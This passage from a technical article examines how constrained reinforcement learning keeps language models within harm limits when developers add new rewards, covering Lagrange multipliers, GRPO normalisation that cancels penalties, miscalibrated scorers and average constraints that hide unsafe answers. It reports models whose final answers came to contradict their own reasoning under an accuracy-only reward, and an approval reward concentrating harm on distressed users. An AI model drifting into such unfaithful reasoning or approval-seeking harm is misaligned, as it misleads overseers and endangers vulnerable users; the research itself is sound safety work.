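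RLHF normally includes a KL penalty, so for most language models a weighted sum with the right weight has the same optimum as constrained training. However, that weight is only right for one set of rewards. If the developer adds another reward to a weighted sum, the penalty weight on harm stays the same, so the model's average harm score changes. Constrained training instead adjusts the weight until the model meets a fixed limit on that score.

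*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* describes constrained training as equivalent to finding the policy that does best under the least favourable penalty weight in a set, whereas ordinary training finds the best policy for a single weight. The equivalence requires that the set include the optimal multiplier and that some policy satisfy every constraint by a margin.

### A worked example

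The following example is an idealisation. It assumes that the scores for helpfulness, cost and any new reward are jointly Gaussian over the starting model's answers, meaning that they follow bell curves with linear relationships between them. It also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum. The exponential in the formula then shifts the averages without changing the spreads:

$$\text{average cost} \;=\; \mu_c + \frac{\operatorname{cov}(r,c) - \lambda \operatorname{var}(c)}{\beta}$$

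Here $\mu_c$ is the starting model's average cost, and the covariance $\operatorname{cov}(r,c)$ is positive if more helpful answers tend to be more harmful. Suppose all scores start with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, with $\beta = 1$ and $\operatorname{cov}(r,c) = 0.5$. Training for helpfulness alone would raise the average cost to 0.5. Each unit of $\lambda$ lowers it by 1, so a threshold of −1 requires $\lambda = 1.5$. Average helpfulness is then $1 - 0.5 \times 1.5 = 0.25$.

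Now the developer adds a reward $n$, perhaps for user approval, with a weight of 1. This reward conflicts with the limit on harm ($\operatorname{cov}(n,c) = 0.4$) but is unrelated to helpfulness.

| | $\lambda$ | Average cost | Average helpfulness | Average new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the addition | 1.5 | −1.0 | 0.25 | −0.60 |
| After, with a fixed weight | 1.5 | −0.6 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
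| After, with a constraint | 1.9 | −1.0 | 0.05 | 0.24 |

When a reward is added, a model trained with a fixed weight loses 40% of its earlier improvement in safety. With a constraint, the multiplier rises to 1.9 and the average cost stays at −1.

Suppose instead that the new reward is unrelated to both helpfulness and harm. Adding it with a weight of 1 does not change average helpfulness or average cost. But if the developer scales down all three weights so that they add up to the old total of 2.5, this dilutes the penalty. Its weight falls to about 1.07, and the average cost rises to about −0.71. The cost rises because the KL penalty was not scaled down too, so it keeps the model closer to its unsafe starting point.

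A constraint can correct this too. If the weights must still sum to 2.5 and the two rewards are weighted equally, a penalty weight of 1.3 and a weight of 0.6 on each reward return the average cost to −1. Average helpfulness is then −0.05, slightly lower than in the starting model.

In *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, the weights of the unconstrained rewards sum to one, and that sum excludes the constraints' multipliers. Adding an unconstrained reward therefore reduces the weight left for the other unconstrained rewards, but does not directly reduce the weight on the constraints.

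Real scores are not Gaussian. The cost scores that Dai and colleagues plotted, for instance, formed two clusters, one for safe answers and one for unsafe ones. The example's figures are therefore not predictions, but the direction of the effect does not depend on the scores being Gaussian. At the optimum, slightly increasing the weight on any reward raises the average cost if, for the same prompt, the trained model's answers that score higher on that reward also tend to be more harmful.

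### What the other rewards lose

In the conflict example, average helpfulness fell from 0.25 to 0.05, although the new reward was unrelated to helpfulness. The higher penalty on harm ruled out some answers that were helpful but slightly harmful. With the fixed weight, helpfulness had stayed the same and safety had fallen. A constraint therefore moves the loss to objectives without a threshold, but doesn't remove the conflict. If one of these objectives is itself a corrected behaviour, such as a reduced tendency to flatter, the new reward or the higher penalty on harm can still undo the correction.

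Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) report an extreme case in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Their video game agent had to reach a goal while obeying constraints such as staying out of lava and not running out of energy. It could learn the task under any one of five constraints, but with all five at once it learned to obey them and failed at the task entirely. It had settled on trivial behaviour that was hard to leave without violating a constraint.

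Part of the cause was that Roy and colleagues made the multipliers and the weight of the main reward add up to one. This keeps the updates stable, but several violated constraints can leave the main reward with almost no weight. They fixed this by giving the task its own threshold, success in 99% of episodes. The agent then met all the constraints and reached its goal. It learned much faster when the multiplier for this threshold could also raise the weight of the main reward, because that reward gave the agent credit for partial progress.

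For a language model, the equivalent would be a minimum level of helpfulness alongside the maximum level of harm. But each additional threshold needs a score with a meaningful scale and makes it less likely that any model can meet them all.

### When a model is safer than it has to be

An inequality constraint has no effect while the model is well within the limit, because the multiplier then falls to zero. Suppose a model with an average cost of −1.5 starts a new training run with a threshold of −1, and the only reward is the approval reward from the example. The average cost rises by 0.4, to −1.1, and the constraint does nothing to prevent this. A fixed penalty would have been better here, since a weight of only 0.4 would have held the cost at −1.5.

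A constraint doesn't protect improvement beyond its limit, which matters for behaviours that developers keep improving. GPT-5, for example, was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o on OpenAI's test. If a developer had set the limit at GPT-4o's score and never changed it, a reward added later could have undone nearly all of the improvement without breaking the constraint. The developer would have to lower the limit after each improvement worth keeping.

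Moskovitz and colleagues also tried equality constraints, which keep a score from moving far above or below its target. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One score measured how closely a reply's wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. The researchers wanted each score to rise only until it stopped tracking quality. The intent score drifted past this point under inequality constraints, but both scores stayed near their targets under equality constraints. Equality constraints therefore suit a reward that becomes misleading at high values. They would be a strange choice for harm, because training would push a model that had become safer than required back towards the limit.

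### When no model can meet every constraint

If no model can meet all the thresholds at once, the multiplier never settles. Suppose the lowest average cost a model can reach is 0.5 above the limit, and each update adds half the violation to $\lambda$. The multiplier then grows by at least 0.25 per update throughout training, and the rewards have less and less influence.

Theoretical work usually rules out constraints that no policy can meet by assuming Slater's condition, which requires at least one policy to satisfy every constraint by some margin. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO* describes this assumption as reasonable because a model could refuse harmful questions. That is convincing for a single limit on harm, but less so if the developer also limits over-refusal. Unlike a new reward without a threshold, a new constraint can make the constraints impossible to meet together.

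Roy and colleagues tested the failure by requiring an agent never to touch the ground, which was impossible. They kept this constraint for 7.5 million steps, then replaced it with a feasible one for the last 2.5 million. With ordinary multipliers, the penalty kept growing and performance collapsed. When the weights had to add up to one, training remained stable.

Capping the multiplier also prevents runaway growth, but a new reward can make an old cap too low. In the conflict example, $\lambda$ was 1.5 before the addition, so a cap of 1.7 would have been ample. After the addition, meeting the cost limit of −1 requires a $\lambda$ of 1.9, and at 1.7 the average cost is −0.8, which is over the limit. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO* bases its cap on how much more reward the best policy earns than a known safe policy, relative to the safe policy's safety margin. A new reward can increase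 this difference. The developer would then have to raise the cap, the kind of manual adjustment that a constraint was supposed to make unnecessary.

### How the multiplier reaches its new value

The examples so far compare finished models. During training, the multiplier rises only after the average cost exceeds the limit. In the conflict example, the new reward first produces a violation of 0.4. If each update adds half the violation to $\lambda$, the first update raises it from 1.5 to 1.7. If the model then adapts fully, the violation falls to 0.2, and the next update raises $\lambda$ to 1.8. The violation keeps halving as $\lambda$ approaches 1.9. Stopping training early would leave the model over the limit.

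In practice the model does not adapt fully between updates, so the multiplier can overshoot and then swing up and down, as it did in Safe RLHF-V. Momentum, a common technique that carries part of each update into the next, can make this worse. Moskovitz and colleagues found that with high momentum a multiplier could stay high for too long after the model met a constraint, or low for too long after it broke one.

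*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence* shows how such swings can grow. In its simplest example, training changes $x$ to increase the product $xy$ and changes $y$ to decrease it. The solution is $x = y = 0$. With a step size of 0.6, each simultaneous update moves the pair about 17% further from the solution, so it spirals outwards.

Much of the theory therefore concerns the average over all updates, which under suitable conditions approaches the solution even if the latest model does not. The guarantee in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO*, for example, applies to a model drawn at random from all rounds of training. Developers normally release the last model or a checkpoint they have picked, so this guarantee does not cover the model users receive. Moskovitz and colleagues list the same gap as a weakness of their method.

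*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence* narrows the gap with what it calls an optimistic method, which adjusts the multiplier according to where the violation seems to be heading. In place of the latest violation $g_t$, the program uses

$$2g_t - g_{t-1}$$

If the violation has fallen from 1.0 to 0.6, the update uses 0.2, so the multiplier grows more slowly before the model reaches the limit. The paper proves that the last model converges to the optimum, even with several constraints, if training can set the probability of every answer directly. For a neural network, it proves only that the model gets close to the optimum, and how close depends on errors in estimating and carrying out the updates. Both results assume that some policy meets all the constraints at once.

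In a small test with two possible answers, only the first earned a reward, and the constraint allowed the model to give it at most 30% of the time. The starting model already gave it 30% of the time, so it was already the best policy. Standard updates kept oscillating, while optimistic updates settled on the right policy.

The researchers then used the optimistic method on Alpaca-7B with the Beaver reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. It met the safety constraint, while the standard method ended with worse safety and lower reward. But they chose large step sizes to make the standard method unstable, so the result doesn't show how often it does worse at ordinary settings. The test also had only one constraint, although the theory covers several. Both objectives were in place from the start, so the test didn't measure how well either method would respond to a new reward.

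### Why an adjustable weight can do better in practice

Dai and colleagues' adjustable multiplier beat all seven of their fixed weights, even though a fixed weight can have the same optimum. Their grid of weights was coarse, which matters more when the KL penalty is weak. Suppose the model with a bold and a cautious answer initially gives both equally often. With $\beta = 1$, a penalty weight of 0.45, slightly below the correct 0.5, leads it to give the bold answer about 52% of the time. With $\beta = 0.01$, the same weight makes the bold answer about 22,000 times as likely as the cautious one, and a weight of 0.55 does the reverse. When the KL penalty is this weak, a fixed weight that is slightly wrong can give almost the same result as one that is badly wrong. An adjustable multiplier can correct the error, although the same sensitivity makes it more likely to overshoot.

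Training runs also stop long before they reach an optimum, and the equivalence does not apply to the models along the way. A fixed weight that works well after one day may be wrong after three. Moskovitz and colleagues compared constrained training with a weighted sum, using ten initial runs to pick the best weights and ten to find the thresholds. Two of their constrained methods scored higher than the weighted sum. When they trained for three times the original length, the equality-constrained version was also more stable.

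This is better evidence than a comparison with untuned weights, but it comes from one small model and one task. The researchers measured quality with automatic scores for wording and variety, not human judgements. One of their constrained methods did worse than the other two, probably because its training was less stable. It maximised the rewards while capping them, so its objective conflicted with its constraints.

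*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO* also compares fixed and adjustable multipliers, using a method based on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The researchers first trained versions with fixed multipliers of 1, 2, 3 and 4, then continued training the version with a multiplier of 2 while allowing the multiplier to adjust. This improved the results considerably in less than an hour. However, the adjustable version also received extra training and used an additional cost model, so the adjustment may not account for all of the improvement.

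*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) found that in GRPO, adding up the rewards before normalising them can change their effective weights and undermine the constraint's multiplier.

### Has anyone tested the addition of a reward?

A direct test would start with a model that meets a safety threshold and add a conflicting reward. Researchers would train one copy with the old penalty weight and another with an adjustable multiplier, then measure harm in both. No one appears to have published this test on a language model, although a few experiments come close.

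Roy and colleagues tested fixed penalty weights on a game agent as they added rules. The agent first had to look at a marker 90% of the time while travelling to its goal. All seven weights they tried enforced this rule, and many also left the agent good at its task. They then added a rule to avoid lava 99% of the time and tried all 49 combinations of weights. Only two produced an agent that obeyed both rules and performed well. When they added a third rule, about energy, none of the 343 combinations did.

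So most weights that worked for the first rule failed once a second was added. This supports the case against fixed weights, with some reservations. Roy and colleagues trained every agent from scratch, so they didn't test whether an agent would lose a behaviour that had already been corrected. They also added penalties, not rewards. Their constrained agents handled five rules, but with the help of the success threshold and over 10 million training steps, compared with 3 million for each agent in the weight search.

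Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Preference Optimization*, come closer to the case of a developer adding an objective to a finished model. In one experiment, they trained Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, first for harmlessness and then for helpfulness. They trained one version with a harmlessness term in the second stage and one without. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the version with the term won about 76% of the time on each of two harmlessness test sets and slightly more than half the time on helpfulness, so keeping the term did not visibly reduce helpfulness.

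The term gives a comparison more weight in training when the more helpful answer is also the less harmful one, and less weight when the two objectives disagree.

The difference was larger in an artificial test with four objectives. Lou and colleagues trained a model in four stages to include a different marker in its answers at each stage. They then counted how many answers contained each one:

| | First marker | Second | Third | Fourth | All four |
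|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier objectives kept | 98.0% | 77.7% | 64.7% | 83.3% | 50.3% |
| Earlier objectives dropped | 10.7% | 1.3% | 0% | 99.7% | 0% |

A single answer could contain all four markers, but training on each new marker almost erased the earlier ones unless the old objectives stayed in the training. A limit on harm likewise protects a model only in training runs that include it. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) makes a related criticism of Safe RLHF, that developers cannot add a new preference without retraining.

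Lou and colleagues formulate their method as a constrained problem, with a minimum level for each earlier objective. In their experiments, however, they fixed the weight on the earlier objectives at 0.1 by hand. Their results therefore show that it helps to keep an old objective in training, even with a small fixed weight. An adjustable multiplier might have raised that weight when the third marker fell to 64.7%, but they did not try one.

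## Does an adjustable penalty still work in current training methods?

Safe RLHF updates the language model with PPO. Many developers now use GRPO instead, which rescales the rewards for each prompt before every update. This can weaken a penalty on harm or cancel its multiplier. Researchers have proposed fixes and tested them on small models, mostly with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

### How GRPO scores an answer

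PPO needs a value model, which predicts how much reward to expect, so that training can tell whether an answer did better or worse than expected. It is typically about as large as the language model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, does without it. The language model writes a group of answers to the same prompt (64 in that paper), and a reward model scores them. The training program then subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation:

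$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

The result $A_i$ is the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

Two answers that score 1 and 3 get advantages of −1 and +1, and so do two answers that score 1 and 1.02, because the division discards the size of the gap. Developers keep the division because it tends to make training steadier and reduce the number of samples needed, as *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) notes. But DeepSeek-V3.2 uses a variant without it, according to *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chip company NVIDIA.

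### How summing first changes the penalty

With several rewards, the usual practice is to add them up and then standardise the total. With one reward and one cost, the total is $S = r - \lambda c$. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* shows that standardising this total gives the same advantage as

$$A = \frac{\sigma_r}{\sigma_S}\, z_r \;-\; \frac{\lambda\,\sigma_c}{\sigma_S}\, z_c$$

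Here $z_r$ and $z_c$ are the reward and the cost, each standardised separately, and each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation within the group. The effective weight on the cost is therefore $\lambda$ times the standard deviation of the cost, divided by the standard deviation of the total.

Suppose the reward has a spread of 1, the cost has a spread of 0.5, the two are independent and $\lambda = 1$. The total then has a spread of $\sqrt{1 + 0.25} \approx 1.12$, and the effective weight on the cost is about 0.45. Now the developer adds an unrelated reward with a spread of 2:

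| | Spread of the total | Effective weight on the old reward | On the cost | On the new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the addition, $\lambda = 1$ | 1.12 | 0.89 | 0.45 | none |
| After, $\lambda = 1$ | 2.29 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.87 |
| After, $\lambda = 2.24$ | 2.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

Adding the new reward dilutes the harm penalty by half, even though the new reward is unrelated to harm. It also halves the old helpfulness reward, so the balance between helpfulness and harm stays the same, but both now count for less against the KL penalty.

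An adjustable multiplier $\lambda$ can restore the old effective weight on the cost by rising to 2.24. But when the terms are independent, the squares of the effective weights add up to one, so the effective weight on the cost can never exceed one, however large $\lambda$ becomes. Beyond a certain point, raising $\lambda$ mostly weakens the other terms.

A reward with a large spread can dominate training. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one score for accuracy and another for readability. When they summed the scores before standardising them, a three-billion-parameter Llama model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, but its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model answered in easy English instead of Japanese and got a readability score of 0.99. GPT-4o-mini preferred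 the trained model's translations to the original model's 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% when the researchers standardised each score separately.

A reward with a tiny weight can also become too strong. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) analyses a model that earns its main reward for agreeing with the majority of its own answers, plus a small additional reward. If all the answers in a group agree, they all get the same main reward. Only the additional reward then varies, and dividing by the spread raises it to full strength. The same would happen if a developer gave a new reward a weight of 0.01 and the model's answers to a prompt were all equally safe and helpful.

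### Standardising each term first

The repair is to standardise each term separately and apply the weights afterwards:

$$A = \lambda_r z_r - \lambda z_c$$

The weights then have the effect the developer intended. A weight of 0.01 stays at 0.01, and a reward with a large spread doesn't automatically get more influence. Adding a third standardised term doesn't change the weights on the first two.

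Adding a reward can still dilute the existing ones. Ichihara and colleagues show that with $K$ uncorrelated rewards of equal weight, each has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the final advantage, which is 0.71 for two rewards and 0.58 for three. In their method, each existing reward contributes as much as before, and its correlation falls only because the total has grown. Liu and colleagues also rescale the combined advantages across the whole batch of prompts, so that the total does not grow with the number of rewards. This makes training more stable, but it reduces the contribution of each existing reward when a new one is added.

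Constrained GRPO, the method in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, has a different source of coupling because it makes the multipliers and the weight of the main reward add up to one, as Roy and colleagues' game agent does. Raising one multiplier therefore reduces the weight on everything else. The new order of operations removes the distortion from the shared division but doesn't remove this coupling.

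Separate standardisation also changes what the multiplier penalises. Suppose the cost is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one. In a group of 16 answers, an unsafe answer's standardised cost is about 3.9 if it is the only unsafe one, but 1 if eight are unsafe. If all 16 are unsafe, subtracting the average leaves zero, so the penalty has no effect on the prompts where the model most needs correcting. This happens whichever order the developer chooses.

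### Tests on a grid, a driving simulator and arithmetic

Constrained GRPO compared the two orders of operation in three settings, none of which involved harmful text. In the simplest, an agent had to cross a 10-by-10 grid to reach a goal. A fifth of the squares were lava, and the agent's battery ran down unless it stopped to recharge. The constraints limited lava contact and low battery to a rate of 1% each.

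With summed rewards, both rates fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, although the multipliers were small. With separate standardisation, the rates rose towards 1%, and training was steadier across five runs. In a companion test with fixed weights, when rewards were summed before standardising, a lava weight of only 0.01 nearly eliminated lava contact, and the agent reached its goal less often. The agent earned its reward only at the goal, so in many groups probably only the penalties varied, and dividing by the standard deviation raised them to full strength. Summing before standardising can therefore make a penalty too strong as well as too weak.

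The driving test used a three-billion-parameter model that reads camera images and plans the next four seconds of a car's path. The researchers required it to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each 99% of the time. The main reward included progress and comfort. In the arithmetic test, models solved school word problems. The main reward favoured short answers, and the constraints covered correctness, format and giving a whole number.

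| Test | Summed first | Standardised separately |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, real scenes (overall score) | 0.743 | 0.774 |
| Driving, synthetic scenes (overall score) | 0.436 | 0.516 |
| Arithmetic, 1.5 billion parameters (correct answers) | 64.0% | 71.2% |
| Arithmetic, 3 billion | 75.1% | 80.2% |
| Arithmetic, 7 billion | 73.1% | 88.7% |

In the driving runs, the multiplier worked only when the rewards were standardised separately. With summed rewards, the multiplier for staying on the drivable area rose almost to its maximum of one, but the model never reached the 99% target in training and for a long time kept improving its progress along the route instead. With separate standardisation, the model improved on this constraint within about 1,000 steps. At around step 2,500 its collision record got worse, and the collision multiplier rose sharply in response. Because the multipliers had to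 add up to one, the drivable-area multiplier fell.

This is close to what a developer would want when a corrected behaviour starts to slip, although no one had added a reward. But meeting a constraint in training does not guarantee that the model meets it elsewhere. The model fell short on new scenes, staying on the drivable area in 92.8% of the real ones. In arithmetic, the models met their correctness thresholds of 75%, 90% and 95% on the training questions but missed all three on the test questions.

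Constrained GRPO compares less favourably with PPO with Lagrange multipliers, which scored 0.737 on the real driving scenes and 0.536 on the synthetic ones, and solved 89.1% of the arithmetic problems with the largest model. Constrained GRPO was better on some of these measures and slightly worse on others. Its clearest benefit over PPO at this size is that it doesn't need a value model.

### When the multiplier cancels

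In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) directly tested constraints on harmful answers using Qwen3-VL-2B, a two-billion-parameter model that takes both images and text. Han set limits of 10% on harmful help and 10% on refusals of benign requests. The scorer, a separate, unmodified model with four billion parameters, estimated the probability $p$ that the answer to each harmful prompt gave real help with the request.

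On these prompts the basic reward was $1 - p$ and the penalty was $\lambda p$, which makes the total $1 - (1+\lambda)p$. Standardising it within a group gives

$$A_i = -\frac{(1+\lambda)(p_i - \bar p)}{(1+\lambda)\operatorname{std}(p)} = -\frac{p_i - \bar p}{\operatorname{std}(p)}$$

The factor $1+\lambda$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so the multiplier has no effect on the model. This happens because harm is the only part of the score that varies for a harmful prompt. A fixed weight would cancel in the same way.

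DeepSeek-R1's training was set up similarly, scoring responses to each general prompt for either helpfulness or safety. Standard GRPO ignores the weight on a reward when that reward is the only one that varies within a group.

In Han's test of standard GRPO, the penalty failed even though it used a rescaled version of $p$, which made the cancellation inexact. In three runs the multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, yet 10.2% of answers to adversarial test prompts were harmful, compared with 8.9% without any limits. Standardising the reward and the cost separately, as in Constrained GRPO, restored the multiplier's effect, as did leaving out the division by the standard deviation.

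### A scorer with the wrong average

Updating the multiplier also requires an accurate measure of how often the model misbehaves. The program compares the scorer's average with the limit, so the average has to match the real rate. Developers usually choose scorers for how well they rank answers, which is enough for comparing answers within a group but not for updating the multiplier.

Let $\varepsilon$ be the limit, $h$ the real rate of harmful answers and $b$ the amount by which the scorer overestimates it. The multiplier stops moving when $h + b = \varepsilon$, so training aims for a real rate of

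$$h = \varepsilon - b$$

Han derives three possible outcomes, which the following figures illustrate for a limit of 10%:

| Scorer's error | Rate that training aims for | What the multiplier does |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | Settles between zero and its cap |
| 16 points too high | −6%, which is impossible | Climbs to its cap and stays there |
| 15 points too low | 25% | Falls to zero if the model is already below 25% |

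At its cap, the multiplier acts as a fixed weight, and at zero the constraint is switched off.

Han's scorer had the second problem with refusals. On benign training prompts, it gave an average refusal probability of 0.18, but only 2% of the answers were refusals. The refusal multiplier kept rising, reaching 1.5 to 3.0 by the end of training, and pushed the model to refuse less. Although the penalty applied only to benign prompts, this pressure interfered with teaching the model to refuse harmful ones.

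Han corrected the averages by labelling a few hundred training answers with another language model and fitting a curve that converts the scorer's probabilities into realistic rates without reversing their order. About 200 labels per question reduced the bias to about 0.01. Only the penalty and the multiplier update used the corrected values. The basic reward still used the raw probabilities, because the curve has flat stretches that would give different answers the same score.

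| Average of three runs | Harmful answers to 1,037 adversarial prompts | Refusals of 100 benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, no limits | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Limits, uncorrected scorer | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Limits, corrected scorer | 4.8% | 4.0% |

The runs with limits standardised the terms separately. With the corrected scorer, harm was lower than under standard GRPO in every run. Harm also fell from 28.9% to 12.8% on HADES, a set of image-based attacks not used in training.

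Over-refusal rose to 4%, well inside the 10% limit, and the increase is only about three refusals out of 100 prompts. On a larger pool of 400 benign prompts, the corrected version refused 1% to 2%. For comparison, Han gave the untrained model a written instruction to decline harmful requests. The instruction reduced harm to 5.0%, but the model then refused 25% of the 100 benign prompts.

The harm rates depend on the judge, which received only the text. In one set of runs without the division, a stricter judge that also received the images classified 12.6% of answers as harmful with the corrected scorer and 20.8% with the uncorrected one. The text-only judge had classified 7.1% and 12.7% as harmful. The corrected scorer led to fewer harmful answers under both judges, but the absolute harm rate is uncertain.

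Han tested the three outcomes by distorting the probabilities from another scorer, a commercial model called Jev, without changing their order. Inflated probabilities drove the multipliers to their cap of 10 in every run. Deflated probabilities switched the constraint off, and 12.2% of answers were harmful, compared with 7.5% for the undistorted scorer. A developer who checked only how well the scorer ranked answers would have missed the problem.

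The most worrying result for corrected behaviours comes from an eight-billion-parameter model that already met the limit on harm. The constraint stayed inactive with the corrected scorer, as it should, but with the uncorrected scorer it was badly calibrated and raised harm from 3.7% to 4.7%.

A correction can also go out of date. The refusal bias hardly changed during training, but the harm bias shifted as the model's answers changed, so Han took labels from a whole training run. A reward added later could lead the model to write kinds of answers that the labels didn't cover. The developer would then have to check the averages again, and couldn't tell from the multiplier that they were wrong.

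### Fixed and adjustable weights in GRPO

Separate standardisation also makes fixed weights work better, so some of the gains in these experiments may not come from adjusting the multiplier. Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Faithful GRPO* with models that answered questions about the positions of objects in pictures. The constraints required the models' written reasoning to lead to the final answer and to describe the picture correctly.

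When the researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model only for correct answers in the right format, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 65.1% over 1,000 steps. Meanwhile, the share of answers that contradicted the model's own reasoning rose from 7.4% to 26.1%. A reward that ignored this behaviour had made it much worse. Adding the constraints almost eliminated the contradictions, with or without adjustable multipliers:

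| | Accuracy | Answers that contradicted the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for accuracy and format only | 65.17% | 26.12% |
| Added terms with fixed weights of 1 | 66.32% | 1.11% |
| Added terms with adjustable weights | 67.16% | 1.73% |

Kancheti and colleagues credit most of the improvement to standardising the rewards separately. Their comparison supports this only in part, because a version that summed the rewards first, using different terms and weights, also cut contradictions to 4.22%. The adjustable multipliers added 0.84 points of accuracy and allowed slightly more contradictions, which is what a constraint is meant to do. But a fixed weight of 1 also worked well here, and the researchers did not test whether it would still work with another reward added.

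Han's experiments make a stronger case for adjustment. With the Jev scorer and no division by the standard deviation, a fixed harm weight of 2 did about as well as the adjustable one, with 8.1% and 7.6% harmful answers in single runs. But Han took the value of 2 from the peak of the adjustable run. A weight of 1.42, where that run ended, left harm at 12.0%, about the same as with no limit. In theory, a weight fixed at the final multiplier has the same optimum, but these runs ended after 80 steps, before reaching it. With the other scorer, the weight of 2 left harm at 9.7%, compared with 7.1% for the corrected adjustable version.

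Results from robotics are mixed. *SafeDojo* (2026) used the same separate standardisation to train a robot arm to complete tasks without hitting obstacles. On one simulated task, the arm finished without a collision in 48% of attempts when trained with an adjustable multiplier and 46% with a fixed one. Including attempts with collisions, it completed the task more often with the fixed multiplier, 68% compared with 60%.

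The starting value of the multiplier made a much larger difference. The rate of success without a collision was 58% when the multiplier started at 0.2 and 26% when it started at 0.6, although training could adjust it in both cases. The researchers explain that training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, too few for the starting value to stop mattering. Han had a similar problem at the tightest limit, 5%, where the multiplier was still rising when training ended.

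## Can an average constraint hide unsafe answers?

Safe RLHF limits the average cost over all prompts, so very safe answers to some prompts can make up for unsafe answers to others. Suppose a model answers two prompts, one with a cost of −10 and the other with a cost of +5. The average is −2.5, which is below a limit of zero, but the second answer is unsafe. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, which gives this example, calls the effect safety compensation.

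An average constraint can also hide unsafe answers in real training. Safe RLHF lowered the average cost of answers from Llama3.2-3B, a small open model, to −6.92, but 23% of the answers still had a cost above zero. Another test started from a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Training with the average constraint did not make this model any safer, because the constraint was already met.

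### How a new reward can concentrate harm

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* shows that the best policy under an average constraint trades reward against cost at the same rate, the multiplier $\lambda$, on every prompt. Training therefore allows more harm wherever this raises the reward by more than $\lambda$ per unit of cost. If a new reward function gives high scores to harmful answers to one kind of prompt, harm rises on those prompts. The multiplier then brings the average back down, partly by making answers to other prompts safer than before.

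Suppose, in the earlier bell-curve example, that half the prompts are practical questions and half come from distressed users. Both groups start at an average cost of −1, which is also the limit. The developer then adds a reward for user approval. This reward is unrelated to harm on practical questions, but on distressed users' prompts it varies widely (a standard deviation of 3) and has a correlation of 0.8 with cost.

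| | $\lambda$ | Average cost, practical questions | Average cost, distressed users | Overall average | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the addition | 1.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 16% |
| After, with a fixed weight | 1.5 | −1.0 | +1.4 | +0.2 | 54% |
| After, with a constraint | 2.7 | −2.2 | +0.2 | −1.0 | 30% |

The constraint does much better than the fixed weight. But the share of unsafe answers nearly doubles, and 58% of the answers to distressed users are now unsafe. A developer who watched only the average cost would miss this, because the average stays exactly at its limit.

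### Penalising each unsafe answer

Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO) stops safe answers from earning credit that unsafe ones can use. It counts a cost only if it is above zero:

$$\{C(x,y)\}^+ = \max\big(C(x,y),\, 0\big)$$

In the two-prompt example, the costs of −10 and +5 become 0 and 5, and their average is 2.5. This average can be zero only if every answer is safe, so limiting it to zero is equivalent to constraining each answer.

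In each training step, the language model writes a batch of answers, and the program labels those with a cost above zero unsafe. It trains the model on the safe answers for helpfulness alone. For the unsafe answers, it weights the reward and the cost as Safe RLHF does. It then raises $\lambda$ in proportion to the batch's average violation, up to a cap.

Unlike the multiplier in Safe RLHF, $\lambda$ never decreases. The researchers do not treat it as a Lagrange multiplier because the usual theory needs a policy that satisfies the constraint by some margin, and no policy can do that when the rectified cost cannot go below zero.

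They compared RePO with Safe RLHF on two models. For Alpaca-7B they used the Safe RLHF model that Dai and colleagues had released.

| Model and method | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before training | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
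| Llama3.2-3B, before training | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

The cost model and GPT-4 evaluations used partly different sets of prompts, so the last two columns are not directly comparable. RePO does better in both, and its advantage is larger according to GPT-4, which was not used in training. The average helpfulness reward rose slightly on both models with RePO and fell on both with Safe RLHF.

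RePO suits the distressed-users case better because its penalty applies only to unsafe answers, so extra caution on practical questions cannot offset them. But it does not guarantee that every answer is safe, and about 9% of the Llama model's answers still violated the constraint. While any violations remain, $\lambda$ keeps rising until it reaches its cap, and a large enough new reward can then outweigh the penalty, as in Safe RLHF-V.

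RePO also removes any pressure to make an answer safer once its cost is below zero. An answer with a cost of −0.1 is treated the same as one with −10, so a small error in the cost model can let an unsafe answer through without a penalty. The average cost stayed far below zero in these experiments, but a later reward could move many answers towards zero before the penalty took effect.

### Testing the model before release

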